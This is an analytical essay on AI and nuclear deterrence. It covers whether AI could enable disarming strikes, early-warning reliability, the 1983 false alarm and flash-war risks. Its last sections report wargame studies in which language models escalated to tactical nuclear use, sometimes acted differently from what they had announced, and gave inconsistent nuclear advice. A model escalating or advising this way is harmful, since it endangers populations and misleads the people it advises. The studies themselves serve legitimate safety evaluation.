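None of the attacked programmes belonged to a state that already had nuclear weapons. This does not by itself show that the threat of nuclear retaliation deterred attacks, because governments usually strike these programmes to prevent a first bomb. The targets would therefore be non-nuclear states even if nuclear weapons deterred nobody.

Better evidence comes from cases where a government considered attacking an existing arsenal but held back. In August 1969, during the border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had only a small arsenal and could not have matched Soviet retaliation, but the Soviet Union did not attack. China's few bombs may have helped deter it, and so may the prospect of a long war against an enormous population and the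 cool American response.

The United States came close to attacking North Korea before North Korea had a proven bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a full war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The administration negotiated instead, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea's large army and its artillery within range of Seoul had already provided much of the deterrence that nuclear weapons would provide later. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Neither country could threaten Israel with a war on that scale, and Iraq was already fighting Iran.

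A state that survives a preventive attack may decide that it needs a nuclear weapon to prevent another. Garowe Online's *Iran claims five tankers hit in Hormuz* reported that in December 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iranians were debating whether to change their nuclear doctrine. He added that the religious ruling against nuclear weapons had been the late supreme leader's, but he did not announce a new policy. Building a bomb would expose Iran to attack until the weapon was ready. American intelligence agencies watch the Isfahan site and, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations, are highly confident that they would detect any attempt to dig out the uranium there.

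## Whether AI could let one state destroy another's retaliatory forces

Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was attacked in 2025 and 2026. To attack a nuclear-armed state with as little risk of nuclear retaliation, a government would first have to destroy or block nearly all of that state's nuclear weapons. Strategists call this a disarming strike, or a "splendid first strike" if no weapons survive. It is an extreme form of counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. A successful disarming strike would also weaken the threat of total war, because the victim would have to fight on without nuclear weapons against an enemy that still had them.

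In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked whether AI could let one state destroy another's retaliatory forces. Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker could destroy the weapons where they are, cut the communications leaders need to order their use, or shoot down the missiles that survive. It could also combine all three.

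### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Silos do not move, so an attacker who knows where they are mainly needs accuracy. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within 200 metres of where it lands. If half of all warheads land within 200 metres of their target, each has a 50 percent chance of success. If half land within 100 metres, the chance rises to about 94 percent.

States therefore keep some of their missiles on trucks and submarines. To destroy a truck, the attacker must spot it, tell it apart from other vehicles, follow it, pass its position to a weapon, and hit it before it gets away. Half an hour after the last sighting, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the attacker needs only 15 minutes to strike, the area shrinks to a quarter of that.

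AI could speed up most of these steps. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI system could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available.

The defender has some simple countermeasures. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to search. Nets over roads hide movement, and decoys increase the number of apparent targets. Suppose there are 900 decoys among 100 real launchers, and the attacker's AI classifies each vehicle correctly 95 percent of the time. The attacker would aim at 95 launchers and 45 decoys, and overlook five launchers. It could target more launchers by acting on weaker evidence, but it would waste more weapons on decoys. In a crisis the defender could also shoot down satellites to create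 gaps in coverage, though that might start a war.

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mostly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and ship noise drowns out. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might detect a submarine from a faint pattern across thousands of sensors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they pass through. The attacker would still have to follow each one into the open ocean.

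The defender can jam those sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or move its submarines out of reach. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

### Cutting leaders off from their weapons

Leaders need working networks to learn of an attack, decide on a response and send orders to launch crews. An attacker would have to break into those networks beforehand, stay hidden, shut them down at the right moment, and keep them down until it had destroyed the weapons. Fearon expects the disruption to be temporary, so a cyberattack on communications would only delay retaliation unless the attacker destroyed the weapons before the networks recovered.

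AI could help find weaknesses in the networks that connect commanders to their nuclear forces, and exploit them quickly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to paralyse a nuclear response. Commanders in a bunker 700 metres underground are beyond the reach of any missile, but they could not order a retaliation if a cyberattack cut them off from their forces.

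States usually protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. Malware can still cross one, as Stuxnet did to reach Iran's centrifuges. A defender can add spare communication channels and codes printed on paper. It can also give officers authority to launch if they lose contact with the capital, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, but this gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

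Cyberattacks may also discourage an attacker, because a government that suspects its own networks are compromised cannot be sure that a complicated operation will work. Fearon thinks this doubt could make peace slightly more likely if both sides share it, but a state that could remove intruders from its own systems while crippling its rival's would gain a large advantage.

### Intercepting what survives

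A missile defence must detect each launch, calculate the missile's path, distinguish the warheads from any decoys, and guide an interceptor to each warhead. Against a long-range missile, it has about half an hour to do this. AI could improve tracking and sorting, but Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects it to help more by lowering costs. If AI made satellites and weapons research much cheaper, a state might be able to build surveillance and defence systems in space on a scale that nobody can afford now.

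A missile defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop retaliation with the weapons that survived a first strike. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, this is why American missile defence alarms Chinese experts more than any other development. They expect an American first strike to destroy most of China's weapons, leaving few enough for a small number of interceptors to stop.

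The retaliating state can overload the defence with decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also retaliate without missiles. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, and Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Such devices would make retaliation very hard to stop, but the discovery of one might start a war.

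### Why 95 percent is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. Five launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Smallest prize that justifies the attack |
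|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 170,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1,760 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 116 |

The last column uses a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Let *π* be the chance that no launcher survives, *D* the harm to the attacker from retaliation and *I* the attacker's loss from making the attempt. The attack is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. In the table, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. The formula treats one surviving launcher as just as harmful as five, which is reasonable if a single missile can destroy a capital. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads.

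Methods of attack that would fail alone can succeed together. In an example where a state has 100 launchers with one missile each, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and its defences stop 80 percent of the missiles that the surviving launchers fire. The chance that no missile lands is then 37 percent. If there is also an even chance that a cyberattack stops all the surviving launchers from firing, the chance that no missile lands rises to 68 percent. Doubling the number of launchers would reduce the chance without a cyberattack from 37 to 13 percent, but it would not make the cyberattack less likely to work.

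A cyberattack can expose every launcher at once, so their chances of survival are not independent. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of having stolen a list of all their positions and otherwise finds none of them. On average five launchers survive, the same as if the attacker had a separate 95 percent chance of finding each one. But the chance that none survives is 95 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in the independent case.

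Links can also help the defender. If the attacker can follow only 95 launchers at a time, the average is the same again, but five launchers survive every time, so complete success is impossible. The attacker's own systems may also fail together. A 20 percent chance that a leak or a software fault ruins the whole operation would cut the 37 percent chance of complete success in the table to 29 percent, and no improvement in accuracy could raise it above 80 percent. Several kinds of launcher with separate communications may therefore be worth more to the defender than a larger number of one kind.

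Even an imperfect ability to destroy an opponent's retaliatory forces could give a state leverage without an attack. In the earlier example of brinkmanship, state A gave way first because it would accept only a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, against 2 percent for state B. If A's weapons and defences cut its expected losses in such a war from 1,000 units to 400, A would accept a 2.5 percent risk and B would give way first.

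### Whether a leader would trust the odds

A real attacker would not know which row of the table described its situation. Fearon argues that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Engineers can test a missile or a satellite, and AI can improve a simulation, but the simulation still depends on guesses about the enemy. Even a very capable AI system might therefore be unable to reliably estimate the chance of success.

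Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not risk American cities on it. Winter-Levy added that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons.

This is a good argument against a planned attack in peacetime, which Fearon also thinks unlikely. It is weaker in a crisis, when a leader may compare a risky strike with the prospect of being attacked rather than with peace. Leaders can also trust untested plans too much. European generals in 1914 also could not rehearse their offensives, but they attacked anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that people often overrate a new technology early on, before they have seen it fail.

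### Limits of information and limits of computing

Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that computers cannot be relied on to find every weapon in time, however powerful they become. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, separates a claim about information from a claim about computing.

One claim is that an attacker cannot be sure which reports to trust. A sensor may be faulty, an intercepted message may be a trick, and a truck may be a decoy. Collecting more data does not remove this doubt, because the new data may be unreliable too. The attacker needs a theory of which data to ignore, and if that theory is wrong, the attacker will misjudge the enemy.

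The claim about computing concerns sensor fusion, which means combining many sensors' reports into a single picture. Many different arrangements of launchers could produce the same reports, and as data accumulate, the work of sorting through the possibilities can grow faster than the supply of computing power. The calculation could therefore take far too long for an attacker to locate launchers that move every hour.

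Neither claim depends on how capable AI was in 2023, so rapid progress since then does not refute them. But it does weaken the claim about computing, which, as Lin points out, describes the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer, which AI is very good at finding, may be good enough. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that predicting how even a simplified protein folds can be intractable in the worst case, yet AI now predicts the shapes of most real proteins well.

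Finding missiles is harder than predicting protein structures in one respect, because a defender can look for ways to arrange its missiles that confuse the software. An approximate answer is also less useful for a disarming strike. Even finding 95 of 100 launchers, an impressive technical result, would be a disaster for the attacker because the other five could be used to retaliate.

The claim about information is stronger, though better machines could weaken it too. They might design better sensors, send drones to check doubtful reports, or break into the defender's computers and copy its plans. The defender can respond by choosing its movements at random. If a crew tosses a coin at each of six road junctions, its truck could end up in any of 64 places, and there is no plan to steal that would reveal which one. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more broadly that some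 uncertainty about the future remains at any level of intelligence. However, an attacker who can track the truck continuously does not need to predict where it will go.

Geist's argument therefore depends more on whether defenders can keep interrupting the attacker's view than on a theorem. Lin thinks defenders have an advantage, because a state knows its own forces and can test its tricks against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to plan without knowing them. Geist expects AI to be most useful for this kind of deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would make the battlefield harder to understand.

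### Why arsenals may still become vulnerable

Other scholars think the advantage has been moving towards the attacker for some time. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons, because more accurate weapons threaten silos and better remote sensing threatens anything that relies on concealment. It concluded that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. But a rival that sees the United States follow this advice has more reason to fear a first strike. The argument does not depend on superintelligence, and AI would add to trends already under way.

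*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, goes further, suggesting that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, locate every mobile launcher, or produce a missile defence that stops all retaliation. It also allows for weapons that nobody has yet imagined. Fearon objects that if AI may do anything the laws of physics permit, the possible threats are endless and no policy can protect against them. This is a fair objection to planning around such scenarios, but it does not show that a transparent ocean is impossible.

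Much depends on how quickly each side can adapt. When radar made bombers visible, air forces flew lower and dropped strips of metal to confuse it, and when missile defences appeared, states put several warheads on each missile. These changes took years and worked partly because the threats also developed over years. A state that gains a sudden lead in AI might improve its targeting within months, while its rival needs a decade to build new submarines. Winter-Levy calls the period in between a window of vulnerability.

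A state would see some threats to its retaliatory forces coming. It would notice if a rival filled the ocean with sensors or launched thousands of interceptors into orbit, but it might not notice if the rival developed better software for finding launchers in pictures it already collects. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also sees a large lead as the main danger. Even with such a lead, a state would need missiles, aircraft and trained crews to attack the launchers its software found, and Fearon doubts that AI can remove the delays of building and organising them.

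On present evidence, Fearon and Geist are more likely to be right about a large, varied arsenal whose owner has time to respond. A small arsenal that relies mostly on one kind of launcher is less safe, especially against a rival with good missile defences.

### What Chinese researchers fear

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having weapons left after an attack. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, surveys what Chinese experts have written about this. In the most specific assessment she describes, a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could do great harm without making a disarming strike possible, because weakening other states' belief in retaliation would be enough. They also described Chinese and Russian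 concern that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers.

Chen and Zhu thought a threatened state could attack the enemy's sensors, use AI to feed them false data, or rely on other kinds of deception. They also thought AI might help keep the peace by giving more reliable information to governments that distrust each other. But they feared that an arms race would push states to deploy unsafe AI systems, and that governments would eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

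More recent Chinese studies raise similar worries, and Chris Buckley of The New York Times reported on more than 100 of them in November 2026. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chinese researchers warn in these studies that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, and could leave less time for nuclear decisions. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, also cites Chinese scholars who think precise conventional missiles could threaten nuclear forces. A leader might be more willing to order a conventional strike, since it would not require using nuclear weapons first.

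China has about 620 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030. It has also built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. The United States has around 1,800 deployed warheads, and aiming two at each silo would alone use more than a third of them. In July 2026 China tested a long-range missile from a submarine.

None of this proves that American AI can find China's missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the Times investigation reports fears and forecasts and includes no official statement from Beijing. Saalman notes that Chinese analyses draw on Western writing, so they are not independent evidence about the technology. They are better evidence of what Chinese strategists believe. Those beliefs may already matter, since the Times investigation suggests that fear of losing its missiles could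 make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

### How fear can destabilise when no disarming strike is possible

A state can become dangerous because it wrongly believes that its rival could disarm it. Suppose it values peace at 0, a nuclear war that it starts at −900, and a nuclear war in which the rival strikes first at −1,000. It will hold back unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 90 percent. Now suppose its leaders come to believe that the rival's AI can find most of their missiles. Being struck first would then leave them defenceless, which they value at −1,500, so they will attack if they think the chance is above 60 percent, whether or not the rival's AI works.

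The rival then has reason to fear an attack as well, and it may not be able to prove that its software cannot find the missiles. Showing the other side the software might reveal other secrets, and the rival could deliberately make it perform badly in a demonstration. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state which expects to lose its deterrent soon may feel it has to strike while it still can.

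Most frightened states would probably try to protect their weapons before they considered war. Some methods are fairly safe, such as building quieter submarines or sturdier communications, while others are quicker but riskier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less confidence states have in their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that they will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. A state that launches as soon as its sensors report an attack no longer needs its missiles to survive one, but it could also launch in response to a false report.

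## How AI changes early warning and the decision to launch

A state that plans to launch before enemy missiles land has to decide while they are in the air. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives it roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check the warning and choose a response. AI could change how accurate the warning is and how much of that time goes to checking it.

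### From sensor to order

A warning passes through five stages. First, infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars pick up the missile once it rises above their horizon. The sensors' reports are then combined. Officers assess whether the combined picture shows an attack, advisers set out the possible responses, and the leader decides whether to order a launch.

Most of the AI work that the United States has made public concerns detection and data fusion. US warning systems already use semi-automated software to track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile.

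The Pentagon wants software that can fuse radar, satellite images, live video and secret intelligence reports within five seconds, preferably two. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies that closed in September 2026, requires each result to come with a confidence score and visible reasoning. Alerts could go to an analyst who checks them, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated process. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects this demand to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where crews short of interceptors had to decide quickly how to use them. Software bought for conventional missile defence may also affect nuclear warning, because some of the same sensors serve both.

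At the assessment stage, the American company Rhombus Power sells software that predicts what rivals will do. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, about 25,000 of the software's 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, or 78 percent. The rest amount to about 19 wrong predictions a day. Few of the predictions can have been about nuclear weapons, but 78 percent accuracy would be poor for a system that told a president a launch was imminent.

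AI has so far played a smaller part in nuclear advice than in other military work. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though work continued on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The armed forces were more interested in planning and intelligence analysis, and used AI for both in the war with Iran. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Tong Zhao of Princeton University expects planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is very short.

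People still give the order to launch, and both Washington and Beijing have said they should. Chris McGuire, a former American official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs throughout nuclear command and will greatly help early warning, but must stay out of the decision to use the weapons. That separation is harder to maintain in a crisis than to state in a policy, because a president who sees one combined picture and a short list of options is choosing from what the software has selected.

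Russia has revealed much less. Its best-known automated system, Perimeter, passes on the authority to retaliate after an attack, so it provides little evidence of how Russia uses AI to detect attacks.

AI Frontiers reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions, though the most secret programmes might not appear in such requests. The Chinese military is building a network that uses AI to fuse data from its land, sea, air and space units. The Pentagon has reported that China is preparing to launch some of its missiles on warning, with the help of new infrared satellites and large radars. If so, other countries have a growing interest in Chinese sensors being accurate.

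### What an alarm means

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Even with error rates this low, the probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. If the chance of attack on any given day in peacetime is 1 in 100,000, there would be 100 attacks in 10 million days. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9 percent of its alarms would be real. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100, the same number of days would bring 99,000 real alarms and 990 false ones, so 99 percent of alarms would be real.

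| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance that an alarm is real if false alarms are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

The system also misses 1 attack in 100. When it shows no attack, the chance that one is under way is about 1 in 10 million in peacetime and about 1 in 10,000 in the crisis. Accepting weaker signals would reduce missed attacks but cause more false alarms, as in Schelling's seagull example.

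Better sensors alone therefore cannot establish whether an alarm signals a real attack. Someone still has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, and that depends on politics. Agahi similarly argues that AI may detect a launch well without understanding the political and military setting that shows whether it is a threat.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines. Erin Dumbacher writes in *Foreign Affairs* that without Petrov's judgment,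 the Soviet leadership would have had grounds to launch.

Suppose Petrov had put the chance of an American attack that day at 1 in 1,000. With the error rates above, the alarm would have been 91 percent likely to be real. But Petrov later said he did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with five missiles. If only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few, the chance that this alarm was real falls to 9 percent. Soviet ground radars also failed to confirm the launches. If they would have detected 99 percent of real attacks by the expected time, the lack of confirmation lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent.

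In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of an American missile attack, largely because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Better satellites would not have given him that knowledge. A programmer could write his reasoning into software as a rule that small attacks are probably false alarms, but a rival that learned of the rule could then open its attack with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

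The radars were valuable because they were unlikely to make the same mistake as the satellites. If two systems each give a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000 for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days, so a double alarm is almost certainly real even in peacetime. If 1 in 10 of those false alarms comes from shared software and affects both systems, a double alarm in peacetime is only about 50 percent likely to be real. Using one AI model to interpret every sensor could create this problem even while making each sensor more accurate.

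### Launching before the missiles land

Launch on warning means retaliating when sensors detect an attack, before the weapons land. An attacker then gains little by destroying silos, because they will be empty. Schwartz and Horowitz list the policy as one way leaders can limit their own choices to make a nuclear threat more believable.

Whether a leader should launch on an alarm that may be false depends on how many weapons would survive if he waited. Let *W* be the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake and *L* the loss that launching in time would prevent if the attack were real. Launching is better on average only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds *W*/(*W* + *L*).

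Suppose *W* is 1,000 units. If most of the state's missiles are on submarines, the state loses little by waiting, so let *L* be 50. The leader should launch only if he is more than 95 percent sure. If waiting would leave the state defenceless, *L* might also be 1,000, and the threshold falls to 50 percent. If the prior chance of attack that day was 1 in 1,000, an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real. The leader with submarines would wait for more evidence, and the leader whose missiles are vulnerable would launch. If a state fears that AI can find its missiles, its early warning therefore becomes more dangerous, even if its sensors are no worse.

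Faster or less visible weapons leave less time to gather that evidence. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. This is probably too pessimistic for a state with good satellites, because a glider rides into or near space on an ordinary rocket, whose heat an infrared satellite can see at launch. The glider's ability to change course is a harder problem, because the defender may not know until late whether it is heading for a naval base or the capital.

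### Attacks on the warning system

An adversary that breaks into the networks that carry warnings could hide a real attack or trigger a false alarm. Even an intrusion that changes nothing can do harm if the defender finds it, because officers may then doubt the warning system both when it shows an attack and when it shows none.

Faked evidence can raise fears of an attack without any tampering with warning sensors. Dumbacher warns that a deepfake, a convincing false video or recording, could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that a rival was about to strike. An AI intelligence tool might also wrongly report that the rival was mobilising. In 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Suppose a more convincing fake raised a government's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If an unrelated false alarm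 occurred before the fake was exposed, the alarm would seem 91 percent likely to be real instead of 9 percent.

Attacks on satellites are dangerous because many satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American infrared satellites were designed to detect a Soviet nuclear attack, but in 1991 they also gave warning of Iraq's conventional Scud missiles. A country fighting a conventional war with the United States would have good reason to blind these satellites, and Washington might think that country was preparing a nuclear strike.

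The size of that danger depends on what else could explain the loss of the satellites. Suppose the chance that a rival launches a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100, and it would blind the satellites first in half of all attacks. If the satellites otherwise fail on only 1 day in 10,000, losing them means a 98 percent chance that a nuclear attack has begun. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the rival blinds them that day to help its conventional forces, the chance of a nuclear attack is only 9 percent. That is still nine times the original risk, and the state can no longer use those satellites to check whether missiles are coming.

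American policy in 2018 listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear response, and a 2020 Russian decree said much the same of attacks that would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. Yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could not have mistaken the attack for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. It would find a similar attack by the United States much harder to interpret calmly.

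A state that expects to lose its warning systems early in a war has a reason to launch while they still work. It may also act on the first sign of attack because it doubts that it will see a second. Each response makes the state more likely to mistake a conventional war for a nuclear one.

American plans to stop missiles before they take off add to this fear. According to The New Republic, these "left of launch" operations include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers, and the systems used to predict launches increasingly include AI. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that such strikes amount to a first-strike capability, regardless of what the US government calls them. They also depend on a prediction about what a rival will do, which is weaker evidence than a missile in flight.

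### Flash war

In a "flash war", automated systems on two sides would react to each other and escalate a clash before people could understand or stop it. Financial markets had a comparable event in May 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive the main American share index down by about 9 percent, much of it within minutes. The slide ended after an exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices largely recovered.

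Suppose each side's software responds to the other's alert level by setting its own 20 percent higher, and each response takes five seconds. After 12 responses, or one minute, the alert level is nearly nine times what it was. If an officer spent ten minutes checking each step, the same escalation would take two hours, which would leave time for a telephone call. Speed alone does not cause the escalation. If each response were 20 percent lower than the last, the alert level would fall by more than 90 percent within a minute, much as arms races in Richardson's model settle when expense outweighs fear.

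Two states cannot easily test in advance how their military AI systems will interact, because neither will show the other its software. AI Frontiers therefore expects rival systems to meet for the first time in a real confrontation, and thinks miscalculation is then almost certain. The war with Iran gives some reason to doubt this. AI Frontiers quotes a military analysis that called the contest between hidden Iranian launchers and American drones a "90-second war", repeated over several months. These exchanges ran at close to machine speed without becoming nuclear, though Iran had no nuclear weapons.

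Nuclear weapons move much more slowly, and their targets are mostly chosen beforehand, so a flash war is unlikely to begin with them. The greater risk is that a fast conventional clash would damage satellites and radars before leaders clearly understood how it started. They would then have to interpret the next alarm during a crisis, with part of their warning system gone.

### AI players in simulated nuclear crises

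Officers and advisers may ask language models what to do in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders themselves. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, as two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both players publicly announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

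At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield targets, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one player threatened to attack the rival's homeland with strategic weapons. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that randomly made some choices more violent. The same rule caused the unintended escalations in 86 percent of the games, although Jacobs treats them as the models going beyond their own reasoning.

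Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents reduced their level of force after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, which include threats and demonstrations, and after only 18 percent of those that reached tactical nuclear use or beyond. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Time pressure greatly affected GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

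These results are weaker evidence against deterrence than they appear, because the game's scoring encouraged escalation. The player who chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear use damaged both sides' forces, but a player could still win afterward, whereas a real leader deterred by the prospect of total war does not expect to win.

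In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson found signs that the goal of the game affects whether AI players use nuclear weapons. In a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers, the players found ways to avoid war even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons, but they began using nuclear weapons when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players write their own moves, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's design was responsible.

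*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found far less nuclear use than Payne's games did. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. The models answered each question separately, with no opponent or score, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's results.

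The models' inconsistency is more worrying in an adviser. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

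The main criticism of Payne's study is that such games provide data on language models, not on the people who would make the decision, as Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They value wargames because human players bring experience, fear and institutional habits, and can explain afterwards why they acted as they did. They also suggest that models escalate because the books and papers they are trained on contain far more about threats than about ending a nuclear crisis. Payne does not propose letting models make nuclear decisions.

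The criticism is right about human leaders, but it leaves open how much a model's advice would influence them. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, proposes using open-ended wargames to expose failures in AI advisers, and opposes using the wargames' results in planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Exposing failures is a sensible use of Payne's games, which can show that a model that seems cautious in one setting may recommend nuclear strikes in another, even though they cannot predict what a president would do.

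### How AI could make warning safer

The best argument for AI in early warning is that past false alarms often had technical causes. Agahi describes software that could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot patterns in the data that suggest a faulty sensor. Such software might have identified the 1983 alarm as reflected sunlight before Petrov had to judge it. AI could also correct mistaken beliefs about a rival's preparations. Officials at Rhombus Power, in an interview cited by The New Republic, said their software had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that suspicious-looking movements at Pakistani bases were not a step towards nuclear use.

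Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If software took one minute to complete checks that now take five, a leader would have four more minutes to think or call the other side. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a debate between this view and the fear that machines will escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The same technology could have either effect, because a government may use the saved minutes to deliberate, or it may remove a human check and act sooner.

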